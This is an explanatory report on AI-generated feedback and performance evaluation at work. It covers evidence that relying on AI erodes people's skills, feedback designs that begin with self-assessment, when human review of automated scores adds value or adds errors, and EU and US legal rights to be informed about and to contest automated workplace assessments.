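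The study did not randomly assign doctors to get used to AI, so something else that changed over those months may explain the fall in detection. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that the two groups of patients differed. However, the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have risen slightly, which makes the fall harder to dismiss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in this study.

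A Norwegian trial found that doctors did not become worse at finding polyps after a period of using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after the AI was removed. After the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, the share after removal was hardly better than the share before AI. The six experienced doctors' share barely changed, from 28.3% before AI to 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

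Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors probably paid less attention when the AI was off but had not forgotten how to find adenomas. The Norwegian trial can't rule out a small lasting loss, and three of its less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The novices' improvement did not last, which weakens the hope that AI would train doctors.

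Students in one trial did better at mathematics while practising with AI, but not afterwards. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which took place at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, then scored 17% lower on a test. Students with a version that gave hints and withheld answers solved 127% more practice problems but did no better on the test. The hints seem to have removed the harm without adding any learning, so a firm that measured only the practice sessions would have overestimated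 the benefit of both versions.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had to learn a new library (a package of ready-made code). Half could use an AI assistant, and all took a quiz afterwards without it. Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how.

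How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Seven programmers who asked only about concepts, and wrote and fixed the code themselves, averaged 65%. The use closest to automated feedback was repeatedly having the AI check or debug code. The four programmers who did this averaged 24%, the lowest of any group, and took the longest. But this group was very small, and its members chose to work this way, perhaps because they were already struggling.

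Larger studies of real practice are consistent with the idea that some people learn less with AI, but they do not prove it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site. For most users, stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth, but not for those linked to elite student competitions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments often find flat or reduced unaided skill after AI assistance, but cautions that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

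### From AI help to AI evaluation

The colonoscopy, mathematics and programming studies all tested AI that helps people do a task, not AI that evaluates their work. A student may not learn algebra if a chatbot does it for him, but an adviser who gets feedback after a call has still handled the call herself. She keeps practising how to explain probate, so there is little reason to expect her to forget it.

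An adviser may lose the skill of noticing her own mistakes. If the system lists every error each morning, she practises correcting errors but not finding them. The programming trial's result on debugging and the experiment with student reviewers both support this worry. The Polish study is also relevant because the AI did the noticing there too, though during the examination rather than afterwards. A headset that prompts an adviser during a call would match that study more closely than an email the next day. Feedback that supplies finished wording, as Omega Corp's did, is also closer to helping with the work itself than a comment that identifies a problem and leaves her to solve it.

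People most need to notice mistakes themselves when the system is absent or wrong. An adviser who can't tell a good call from a bad one without her AI score also can't tell when the score is wrong, so over-reliance and deskilling can worsen each other. The next section covers a similar risk for managers who approve AI ratings without reading them.

### Does everyone's work become more alike?

When a system scores everyone at a firm against one rubric, staff have a reason to work the same way. Much of this uniformity is desirable. Clients should hear the correct fee from every adviser, and a firm gains nothing from variety in how staff check a caller's identity. But uniformity is undesirable in condolences. If the system rewards one sentence of sympathy, bereaved clients will hear that sentence from everybody.

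There is little direct evidence from workplaces. In the tutoring trial described earlier, one line in the model's prompt led three tutors to adopt the same question. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) examined online chess players, who can have AI analyse their past games. Groups of players with more experience of AI feedback used less varied opening moves, with a correlation of −0.59. Keener players may request more analysis and also study the same popular openings, so the correlation alone doesn't show that feedback reduced the variety. The paper also used changes to the site's feedback feature to look for a causal effect.

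Less variety may be harmless in chess, where some openings are better than others, but it does more harm when nobody yet knows the best method. An adviser who tries a new way of explaining inheritance tax may fail the existing criterion for clarity, even if her clients understand the tax better. If she drops the new explanation to protect her score, her colleagues never learn from it. Human managers with a fixed script can cause the same problem, but ten managers are likely to differ at least a little in their tastes. An employer could exempt a small share of calls from scoring so that staff can experiment, and then compare what clients understood.

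### Feedback that workers can outgrow

Defenders of AI feedback can argue that dependence results from bad teaching. This is sound in principle, but feedback can avoid creating dependence only if it teaches people to judge for themselves. A driving instructor corrects a learner constantly at first, then less, and eventually not at all. AI feedback could be reduced in the same way, and one small trial mentioned earlier found that software testers kept some of their improvement on later tasks.

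The best test of such a design is *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education* (Ates, 2026), a ten-week trial with 1,176 first-year science students at four universities. It randomised 48 course sections to four kinds of feedback on written arguments. One group got comments from two fellow students. Another got comments from GPT-5, an OpenAI model, which pointed out weaknesses but did not rewrite the text. A "reflective" group had to assess their own drafts against the rubric before seeing the AI's comments. A "hybrid" group assessed themselves, received comments from both students and AI, and wrote a short memo on which suggestions they had accepted, changed or rejected. In the final week, every student wrote about a new topic without AI.

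| Feedback | Improvement from draft to revision (points) | Later score without AI (4–16) |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow students | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| AI directly | 3.41 | 11.46 |
| Self-assessment, then AI | 4.07 | 12.61 |
| Self-assessment, fellow students, then AI | 4.31 | 12.88 |

Students who got AI feedback directly did better than those who got feedback from fellow students while the AI was available. Without it, they scored slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students who had assessed themselves first scored 1.15 points (0.39 standard deviations) higher than those who got AI comments directly. The advantage of the two self-assessment designs was larger for students who had started out less skilled at using feedback.

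These students also spent more time and effort on each draft because they had to assess it themselves, and Ates acknowledges that this extra work could explain part of the result. The trial supports putting self-assessment before AI feedback, but it can't show how much the AI feedback added, because no group assessed their own work without getting AI comments afterwards.

Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter*, tested a lighter version with 13,037 students. Students who only received AI comments had an estimated 14.1% chance of taking up a comment. The estimate was 26.2% for students who had to select suggestions, judge their relevance and discuss them with the AI, but 0.1% when the discussion was optional. The students were in successive cohorts, not randomised groups, so other changes may have contributed to these differences. Greater uptake is also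 good only if people reject the wrong comments, and the figures don't separate right comments from wrong ones.

A call centre could adapt the design by asking an adviser to rate two or three of her calls each day before she sees the AI's ratings. Where the two ratings differ, the software would play the relevant passage and she would decide which was right. Doing this for every call would take too long, since even one minute per call would take more than an hour and a half on a day with 100 calls. Her self-ratings should not affect her pay, or she will have a reason to give herself full marks.

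The firm could then reduce the feedback on any criterion that she judges well by herself, and bring it back if her calls get worse. To check how well she judges, a supervisor would need to assess a small sample of the same calls independently, because checking her against the AI would reward her for learning its mistakes. None of the trials here withdrew feedback gradually, so the right pace is unknown. Employers may also be slow to withdraw it, since another automated comment costs them almost nothing and they would never see the skills it kept workers from building.

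## Human judgement and the value of human review

Employers who introduce automated scores usually promise that a person will check them. Full human review requires someone with the authority, information and time to change an assessment. How much it protects an employee depends on what the reviewer's judgement adds.

Judging someone's work means deciding how good it was by weighing whatever seems relevant, without a fixed list of criteria. A manager may know about circumstances that nobody recorded, such as a death in the family. She can weigh reasons that no rubric lists and make an exception when a sensible rule gives a silly result. She can also explain her verdict to the employee and take the blame if it is wrong.

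Defenders of human judgement sometimes claim that people judge more accurately than machines, and sometimes that employees have a right to a human judge. Research can test the claim about accuracy, but the claimed right could hold even if machines were more accurate, just as a defendant has a right to a trial even when the evidence against him is overwhelming.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts, who predict what a person will do by studying the file and forming an opinion, with formulas that combine the facts using fixed weights. In the 20 or so studies he found, the formula nearly always did at least as well as the expert. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33–47% of the studies and experts in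 only 6–16%.

Much of the formula's advantage comes from applying the same weights every time, whereas people get tired and give too much weight to vivid details. But these studies mostly tested predictions that researchers could check later, such as whether a patient would relapse. A call score may never have been tested against any outcome. Meehl's result is therefore a good reason to trust formulas that have predicted real outcomes well, but it gives little reason to trust a score just because software produced it.

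Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, tested a language model as the evaluator. They used data from an earlier experiment in which online workers did a task and human raters assessed them from imperfect but objective evidence of their output. The best possible rating in this situation has a known form. If workers complete $m$ items on average and a rater sees a noisy count of $x$ for one of them, the best estimate of her true performance is

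$$m + k(x - m)$$

where $k$ is the share of the variation in the counts that reflects real differences between workers. With an average of 50, a count of 70 and a $k$ of 0.5, the estimate is 60. Human raters often strayed far from this standard, and were noticeably lenient when they knew that their rating decided a bonus. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, received the same information and came close to the best possible ratings, whether or not the prompt mentioned a bonus.

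The model did much worse without objective evidence. Rilke and Sliwka also asked it to rate the chief executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500 and to give the worst fifth the lowest rating, but it gave that rating to only 0.2% of them. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned this leniency from human writing about leaders, which tends to avoid harsh judgements. An employer with no clear standard of good work can't fix lenient ratings by replacing managers with a model that learned from similarly lenient people.

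### The hardest customers

Meehl himself described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. A formula might predict that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday and be right in most weeks, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore that week's prediction.

At work, the broken leg could be a change in someone's duties. For example, an adviser might agree to take the firm's hardest customers, people who are grieving, angry or in the middle of a family dispute. The table shows how her average score changes if her pass rate with each kind of customer stays the same.

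| | Pass rate, ordinary customers | Pass rate, hard customers | Share of hard customers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her colleagues | 90% | 65% | 10% | 87.5% |
| Adviser, before | 95% | 75% | 10% | 93% |
| Adviser, after | 95% | 75% | 60% | 83% |

She is better than her colleagues with both kinds of customer, yet her score falls by ten points, to below theirs. The manager who asked her to take these calls can explain the fall in a sentence. Korn Ferry's *Is AI Mucking Up Performance Reviews?* gives similar examples, such as an employee on a three-month special assignment, or one who is missing meetings because she is on maternity leave.

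The firm could record which customers are hard, so that software compares like with like. With her colleagues' mix of customers, she would score 93% again. That is better than relying on a manager's memory, particularly if he remembers such things mainly for people he likes. But somebody has to notice the problem before the firm can record it, and next year's problem will be different. Staff would also have a reason to label every customer as hard. Even with a corrected score, the firm would have to decide how much credit she deserves for volunteering, which depends on what it values.

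People who can overrule a formula, however, tend to treat too many cases as exceptions. The economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on bail. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, describes a laboratory study in which participants who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

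People don't judge work more accurately than AI as a general rule, but they do when they know relevant facts that the record omits. For example, a manager improves an evaluation by adding "she took over the complaints line in March", but probably not by adding "I just feel she's better than this".

### Is there a right to a human judge?

People seem to want more than accuracy from an evaluation. Academe Blog's *Why Accuracy Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises a review of nine studies, in which AI made evaluations more consistent and accurate but did not automatically make them seem fairer to employees.

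One argument for a right to a human judge is that it shows respect. Someone can lose her income or reputation because of an evaluation, and a person who takes the time to consider her work acknowledges this in a way that an automatic process does not. A second is that an employee should be able to ask why she failed, object, and perhaps change the judge's mind. A third is accountability, since a manager who has to defend a dismissal in front of the employee has something to lose if the decision is wrong.

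The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement. They were writing mainly about courts, but the idea fits a workplace quite well. A manager who reviews an adviser may also be reviewed herself, and knows the harm a careless sentence can do.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a survey of Greek teachers in which about three-quarters of the comments expressing reservations about AI grading concerned its inability to take account of individual circumstances. One teacher asked how to grade a child whose family would marry them off at 12 if the school held them back a year. Measuring the child's essay more accurately would not answer that question. A teacher who uses discretion to raise the grade may save the child from the marriage, but the grade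 becomes a less accurate measure of the essay, and a pupil with an equally bad essay and a less sympathetic story gets a lower mark.

One objection is that many managers provide none of these goods. A manager who skims a file, gives no reasons and blames head office for the result shows the employee no respect, and neither does one who marks her down because of her accent. If respect, reasons and accountability matter, employees have a claim to those things, and a human judge is only one way to provide them. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues along these lines in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), concluding that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would often serve people better.

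A language model can already supply some of what human review offers. It can give reasons at any hour and reconsider its verdict when an employee objects, although the reasons it writes may not be what produced the verdict. It can't be accountable, because it has no job or reputation to lose, but a person can be accountable for verdicts that a model makes. A hospital is responsible for its blood tests even when a machine reads them, and a director could be responsible for a scoring system in the same way, as long as she can explain a verdict and change it.

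The remaining right, to a named person who will listen, explain and correct errors, is narrower than the slogan suggests. It matters more when the stakes are high. An adviser loses far more if no human looks at the scores that end her employment than if no human looks at a comment about her use of "um".

### Why a reviewer can add errors

Suppose an AI system rates 200 employees and gets 10 ratings wrong. A reviewer checks all 200 and catches 20% of the errors, which is two, so eight remain. She also wrongly overturns 2% of the 190 correct ratings, which adds about four errors. After paying for the review, the firm has about 12 wrong ratings instead of 10.

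In general, if $N$ is the number of ratings, $E$ the number of errors, $c$ the share of errors that the reviewer catches and $f$ the share of correct ratings that she spoils, the number of errors after review is

$$E(1 - c) + (N - E)f$$

Here that gives $8 + 3.8 = 11.8$. There are 19 correct ratings for every wrong one, so her review reduces the number of errors only if her catch rate is more than 19 times her rate of false corrections. If she wrongly changes 2% of the correct ratings, she needs to catch more than 38% of the errors.

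The same reviewer would be useful with a worse system. If the AI got 60 of the 200 wrong, she would fix 12 of those errors and introduce about three new ones. Review therefore becomes harder to justify on grounds of accuracy as the AI improves, unless the reviewer improves too.

She could also review only the ratings that employees dispute. Suppose they dispute 20 of the original 200, six of them rightly. With only 20 files to read, she might catch half of the six errors and wrongly change 2% of the 14 correct ratings. The total number of errors would fall from 10 to about seven. But hardly anybody disputes a rating for being too generous, and a nervous new employee may not dispute anything, so the firm should also have her review some ratings picked at random.

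### What reviewers do in experiments

Goulas and colleagues gave 1,339 teachers an easier task than most reviewers get. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a checklist marking every answer as correct or incorrect, and a score of 5 out of 10 that was plainly wrong. The right score was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 harsh, and 2 for others, which made it lenient. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the score and half that an AI system had.

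When the score was harsh, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.39 points if it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for the teachers' subjects and regions, the researchers estimated that the error was 22% larger under the AI label. When the score was lenient, the label made no clear difference. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence, but this explanation is shaky because the teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both situations.

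The amount of error that remained under either label matters more for review. The original score was off by three points, and roughly half of that error remained after an expert had checked it with the answers in front of her. Some teachers may have had good reasons to depart from the researchers' scale, and they won't have done their most careful work for a 50-cent donation to charity. But a manager approving a queue of ratings may not be much more careful, and she won't have a checklist.

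Managers who know the employee may make the opposite mistake. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys, in which 242 experienced managers evaluated an imaginary employee and could use or ignore an algorithm's rating. About 60% used the rating when it was high and 42% when it was low. Those who avoided the low rating tended to worry about damaging their relationship with the employee. The Greek teachers had no relationship with the student, which may be why they let harsh scores stand. If so, review by the employee's own manager will mostly remove ratings that seem too low, including some that are accurate.

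Letting managers adjust the final number did not make them more willing to use a low rating. Letting them change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback raised their use of low ratings to 63%, apparently because they felt they understood the calculation. This is encouraging, but the experiment did not measure whether the outcome was fair. In a real firm, a manager could keep changing the weights until a favourite ranked highest.

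Human review is also a weak defence against discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. Some got recommendations from a fair system that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the second group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate, but this group followed its advice just as often as the first group followed the fair system's. The fair system reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

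The participants' pay depended on how the chosen applicant performed, so choosing fairly could cost them money. Real recruiters are under similar pressure. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, people said they would put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI.

Experience doesn't necessarily help people work with AI. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites research on recruiters who seemed to be "falling asleep at the wheel". More experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but they performed worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was higher-quality.

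### Approval without checking

A reviewer can also approve everything without looking. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* describes a trial of AI marking in which British universities and colleges had to keep a human in charge. According to the trial's findings, oversight could shrink to "simply scanning one's eyes" over a student's work, and proper oversight might cancel out the time saved.

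The same conflict arises in a call centre. Listening to one nine-minute call for each of 200 ratings would take 30 hours. A manager who has two hours gets 36 seconds per rating, enough to read a summary and click "approve". She also has an incentive to approve, because she would be personally responsible for wrongly overturning a rating, whereas everybody approves wrong ones.

However, when an employee later shows that the software misheard her accent, the firm can point to the manager's approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the manager's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the reviewer absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the people who chose it.

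*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out conditions for fairly holding someone responsible for what an automated system does. The system must respond to human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. The manager with 36 seconds per rating meets neither condition. The director who set her deadline and the people who bought the software without testing it on different accents come much closer. Reviewers can still deserve blame. If the manager had the recording, an afternoon to listen to it and a written complaint from the employee, and still clicked "approve", the mistake would be largely hers.

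### When managers pass on the feedback

Managers may add more by delivering an AI's feedback than by checking its ratings. In *From Overwhelmed to Empowered*, Nan Jia, one of the researchers behind the Omega Corp experiment, describes a later randomised field experiment run with colleagues. Managers passed AI-generated feedback on to some employees and trained the others without AI. The employees who got the AI's feedback performed better, which the researchers attribute to the feedback's higher quality.

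The results also depended on the manager. Employees adopted more of the AI's feedback and had a more positive attitude to their workplace when their manager had a transformational leadership style, which means building strong relationships with staff and caring about their development. According to USC Marshall's *New Dynamic Duo?*, managers with weak people skills who passed on the AI's feedback achieved about the same results as AI alone. Jia concludes that firms should train such managers in people skills, though some firms might instead use AI alone to save money.

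The researchers randomised the source of the feedback but could not randomise managers' personalities, so managers with good relationships may differ in other ways, such as knowing the job better. The employees worked in financial technology call centres and were mostly well-educated people in their twenties. However, the earlier experiments with sales agents suggest a similar conclusion. *Coaching Sales Agents?* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the weakest agents gained more than the strongest from having a manager pass on the AI's advice.

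None of this shows that managers corrected the AI's mistakes. The gain came from good content and persuasive delivery, and persuasive delivery also makes bad content more convincing. In Jia's interviews and other qualitative evidence, the relationship with the manager mattered only when employees were unsure about the quality of the feedback, which is when a trusted manager can talk someone into following a wrong suggestion. Jia's article in Fast Company Middle East, *AI can hurt worker morale when managers don’t have these specific skills*, says that managers should be mediators rather than messengers and should understand what the AI has produced before they discuss it. She also advises that employees should see the feedback as coming from the manager, but that would mislead them unless the manager also says that an AI did the analysis.

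### What managers lose when they stop watching

A manager who listens to calls learns things the scores don't show, such as that a new form confuses everybody or that one adviser keeps getting the angry customers. *Middle Managers and Performance Evaluations* (2023) explains that firms ask managers to rate their staff because managers know more than anyone higher up about how those people behave at work. If the manager gets her information from the same dashboard as the director, she loses that advantage, and there is much less reason to have her review the ratings.

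Managers who stop listening to calls also get out of practice at telling good ones from bad ones. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automating an industrial process leaves operators to deal with the rare failures but takes away the daily work that taught them how. A manager who hasn't listened to a call for a year has much the same problem when an employee disputes a score.

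She may also become a worse coach. Bernstein and Li point out that supervisors traditionally direct people's attention to what matters most in their performance data. Supervisors can do this only if they know the work and the person. In *The one thing AI feedback tools can't account for* (Dunham, 2026), Anthony Belluccia of The Predictive Index points out that the same sentence can motivate one employee and feel like an attack to another. His company sells behavioural assessments and gains if firms believe this, but most people who have managed a team would probably agree.

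Automation could instead give managers more contact with their staff. A manager who no longer has to spend her days reviewing calls, as those at Omega Corp did, could sit beside a struggling employee for an hour. But if the firm uses the saved time to double the size of her team, she will know each person less well than before. None of the trials here measured what happens to managers' knowledge or judgement over several years, so the worry that automation weakens them is reasonable but not established. As a precaution, managers could listen to a few random calls each week, which would take little time.

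### Conditions for a real review

A reviewer needs the authority to change a rating without asking permission or being punished for it later. Formal authority is not enough if her boss asks her to justify every change but never asks about the ratings she leaves alone.

A reviewer needs the recording, the criterion and the passage that the verdict relies on, as well as the employee's own account. FeedbackWriter, a system for grading university essays, shows how software can supply part of this. According to Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026), it finds the passages relevant to each rubric item, decides whether the student has met it, and drafts a comment that the human grader can accept, edit or reject. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports that students' revisions improved in a randomised trial in a large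 course. The trial shows that this arrangement can produce useful feedback, but not how many wrong verdicts the graders caught.

Time limits how many ratings people can review. Listening to 20 disputed calls of nine minutes each takes three hours, which a firm can spare. A firm that can't spare 30 hours for all 200 calls should say that it reviews a tenth of its ratings, and not claim that a person checks every one.

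The reviewer should also form her opinion independently. Jia mentions hospitals where doctors are not allowed to see an AI's recommendation until they have reached their own judgement, and a reviewer could score the call before she sees the AI's verdict. It is harder to make the reviewer independent of the adviser, because the manager who knows about the difficult customers also has to share an office with the adviser afterwards. The firm could ask the manager for the facts and let somebody else decide how much weight to give them.

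Finally, the firm needs a record of how often reviewers change ratings, in which direction and for whom. Humphreys recommends looking for selective overriding, such as a manager raising low ratings but never lowering high ones. If reviewers change nothing in a year, either the system is excellent or nobody is checking its ratings. A higher rate of changes doesn't prove that the reviewing is good either. The reviewer in the example changed about six of 200 ratings, and four of those changes were mistakes.

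To tell the difference, the firm can have a second person reassess a sample of the ratings without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. It can also tell reviewers that it occasionally plants errors, and correct those errors before they reach anybody's file. If a reviewer catches four out of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%, so the firm would have to repeat the test before drawing conclusions about her. The same catch rate in the pooled results of ten reviewers would be a fairly clear sign that the review isn't working.

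## Legal limits and workers' right to contest

Employers have no general legal duty to test their reviewers like this, and often no duty to have a reviewer at all. The strongest legal protections apply to decisions, such as a dismissal or a pay cut, but feedback can shape how someone works for years without leading to one.

Contestability is a worker's practical ability to learn the reasons for an assessment, challenge it and have it corrected. An adviser who doesn't know that software scores her calls won't ask for the reasons, and without them she has little to challenge.

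The European Union has the most detailed rules. The table shows where they stood on 9 December 2026.

| Law | Whom it protects | When it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Anyone whose personal data an organisation uses | Any use of the data, with stricter rules for solely automated decisions | Applies since 2018 |
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through apps | Automated monitoring, evaluation or decisions | Due in national law by 2 December 2026 |
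| AI Act, ban on emotion recognition | All workers | AI infers emotions from a face, a voice or other biometric data | Applies since February 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | All workers | AI evaluates performance or informs decisions such as promotion and dismissal | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Quality Jobs Act | Workers generally, according to leaked drafts | Algorithmic management | Not yet proposed |

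### Being told

Under the GDPR, an employer must tell workers what personal data it collects, why, and how long it keeps the data. It must also handle the data fairly and openly. A European firm that sent feedback in the name of a manager who never heard the call, as Omega Corp did, would probably break this rule. But an employer has to explain a system's logic only when the system makes solely automated decisions with serious effects. A firm that uses scores only for coaching must tell an adviser that it records and analyses her calls, but it doesn't have to show her the rubric.

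People who find work through apps have a stronger right because the Platform Work Directive covers systems that monitor or evaluate them, even if no decision follows. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) explains that platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance.

Most of these workers still can't use the right in practice. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that 23 of the 27 member states missed the deadline. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, lists the four that met it as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that about ten more had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted the same countries except Lithuania, and found that eight others, including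 Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. A directive binds governments, so a courier in Berlin generally can't use it against an app company until Germany passes its own law.

The AI Act will extend the duty to inform to ordinary workplaces. It classes AI meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, and employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system. This helps an adviser whose scores affect only her coaching, because the duty applies even if the scores aren't used to make a decision. The Act exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, and scoring each adviser's performance is very likely profiling. Employers were due to comply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2027.

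In the United States, workers' protections depend on their state. New York requires employers to give written notice of electronic monitoring, but they don't have to explain how software will evaluate the results. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline and discharge, and has banned the use of AI in those decisions if it has a discriminatory effect. Under both laws, a firm that uses AI only for coaching does not have to disclose the AI, though in New York it must still disclose the monitoring.

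California came close to a broader rule in 2025, when its legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". The bill would have required notice of automated systems used in employment decisions and a human check before they led to discipline or dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that the notice requirements would burden businesses that use even harmless tools. In September 2026, unions were again urging Newsom to sign AI workplace protections, according to CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* (2026).

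Newsom's objection is fair when applied to a law that would cover every spreadsheet, but a call centre that scores all its staff with one system could write a single notice in an afternoon. The work of complying depends mostly on how the law defines a system, which is a reason to define it narrowly rather than to require no notice.

### What employers may collect

Limits on collection apply before anyone uses the data, so an employer can't avoid them by promising to use it only for coaching. The GDPR lets a firm collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and keep it no longer than necessary. The French courts upheld part of Amazon's warehouse fine on that basis. Employers can rarely rely on staff consent, because regulators doubt that people can freely refuse their boss.

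The AI Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as voice or facial expression, so it does not end all scoring of empathy and tone. Under the European Commission's guidelines from February 2025, a call centre breaks the ban if it uses voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but not if it tracks its customers' anger. The ban also does not cover judging emotion from written text.

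A firm can therefore transcribe a call and ask a language model whether the adviser sounded caring. It can also lower her score because the customer sounded annoyed, although customers' tone is a poor measure of her performance. In Britain, where the ban doesn't apply, some of the call centres described earlier already tie pay to sentiment measures.

The Platform Work Directive closes most of this gap for app workers. It bans platforms from processing any personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, whatever the source, and from using private conversations or data from off-duty hours. A courier in Italy will therefore have more protection from software that guesses her mood than a bank's call-centre agent there.

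Unions are backing a New Jersey bill, the FAIR Act. Its campaign site, FAIR Act NJ (2026), says the bill would stop employers from using AI on workers' devices to spy on them off the clock. It would not restrict most recording during shifts, so it would do little for someone whose every call is scored.

### A human in the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person must then be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human step in. Rijo (2026) points out in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the law doesn't prohibit scoring or deactivating drivers.

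Having software produce a score and a person make the decision does not always avoid the article. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret, arguing that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have obtained an explanation, since the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have had to.

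The same reasoning could apply to a firm that buys call scores from a vendor and has managers sign them off. It is less clear how a court would decide whether a manager drew strongly on a score. Whether she opened the recording would be better evidence than how often she agrees with the software, which proves little.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined this kind of evidence in the case of drivers Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber told them it had deactivated their accounts because they had broken its terms. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, nobody at the company spoke to them or heard their side.

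Software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and on paper, two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes internal protocols that required the employees to analyse facts beyond what the software had flagged. In its account of the first trial, which involved four drivers, WageIndicator's *March 2021* notes that both employees had to agree. The judge in that trial accepted that people had made the decisions.

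On 4 April 2023 the appeal court disagreed. Uber said that its team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but it could not show that this was much more than what the court called "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases where the team had talked to a driver after the first block and then decided whether to make it permanent, so it treated the deactivations as solely automated. Uber lost because it couldn't prove what the two employees had contributed. The court did not rule out that review by two employees could be enough, but an employer who relies on human review needs to keep records of it.

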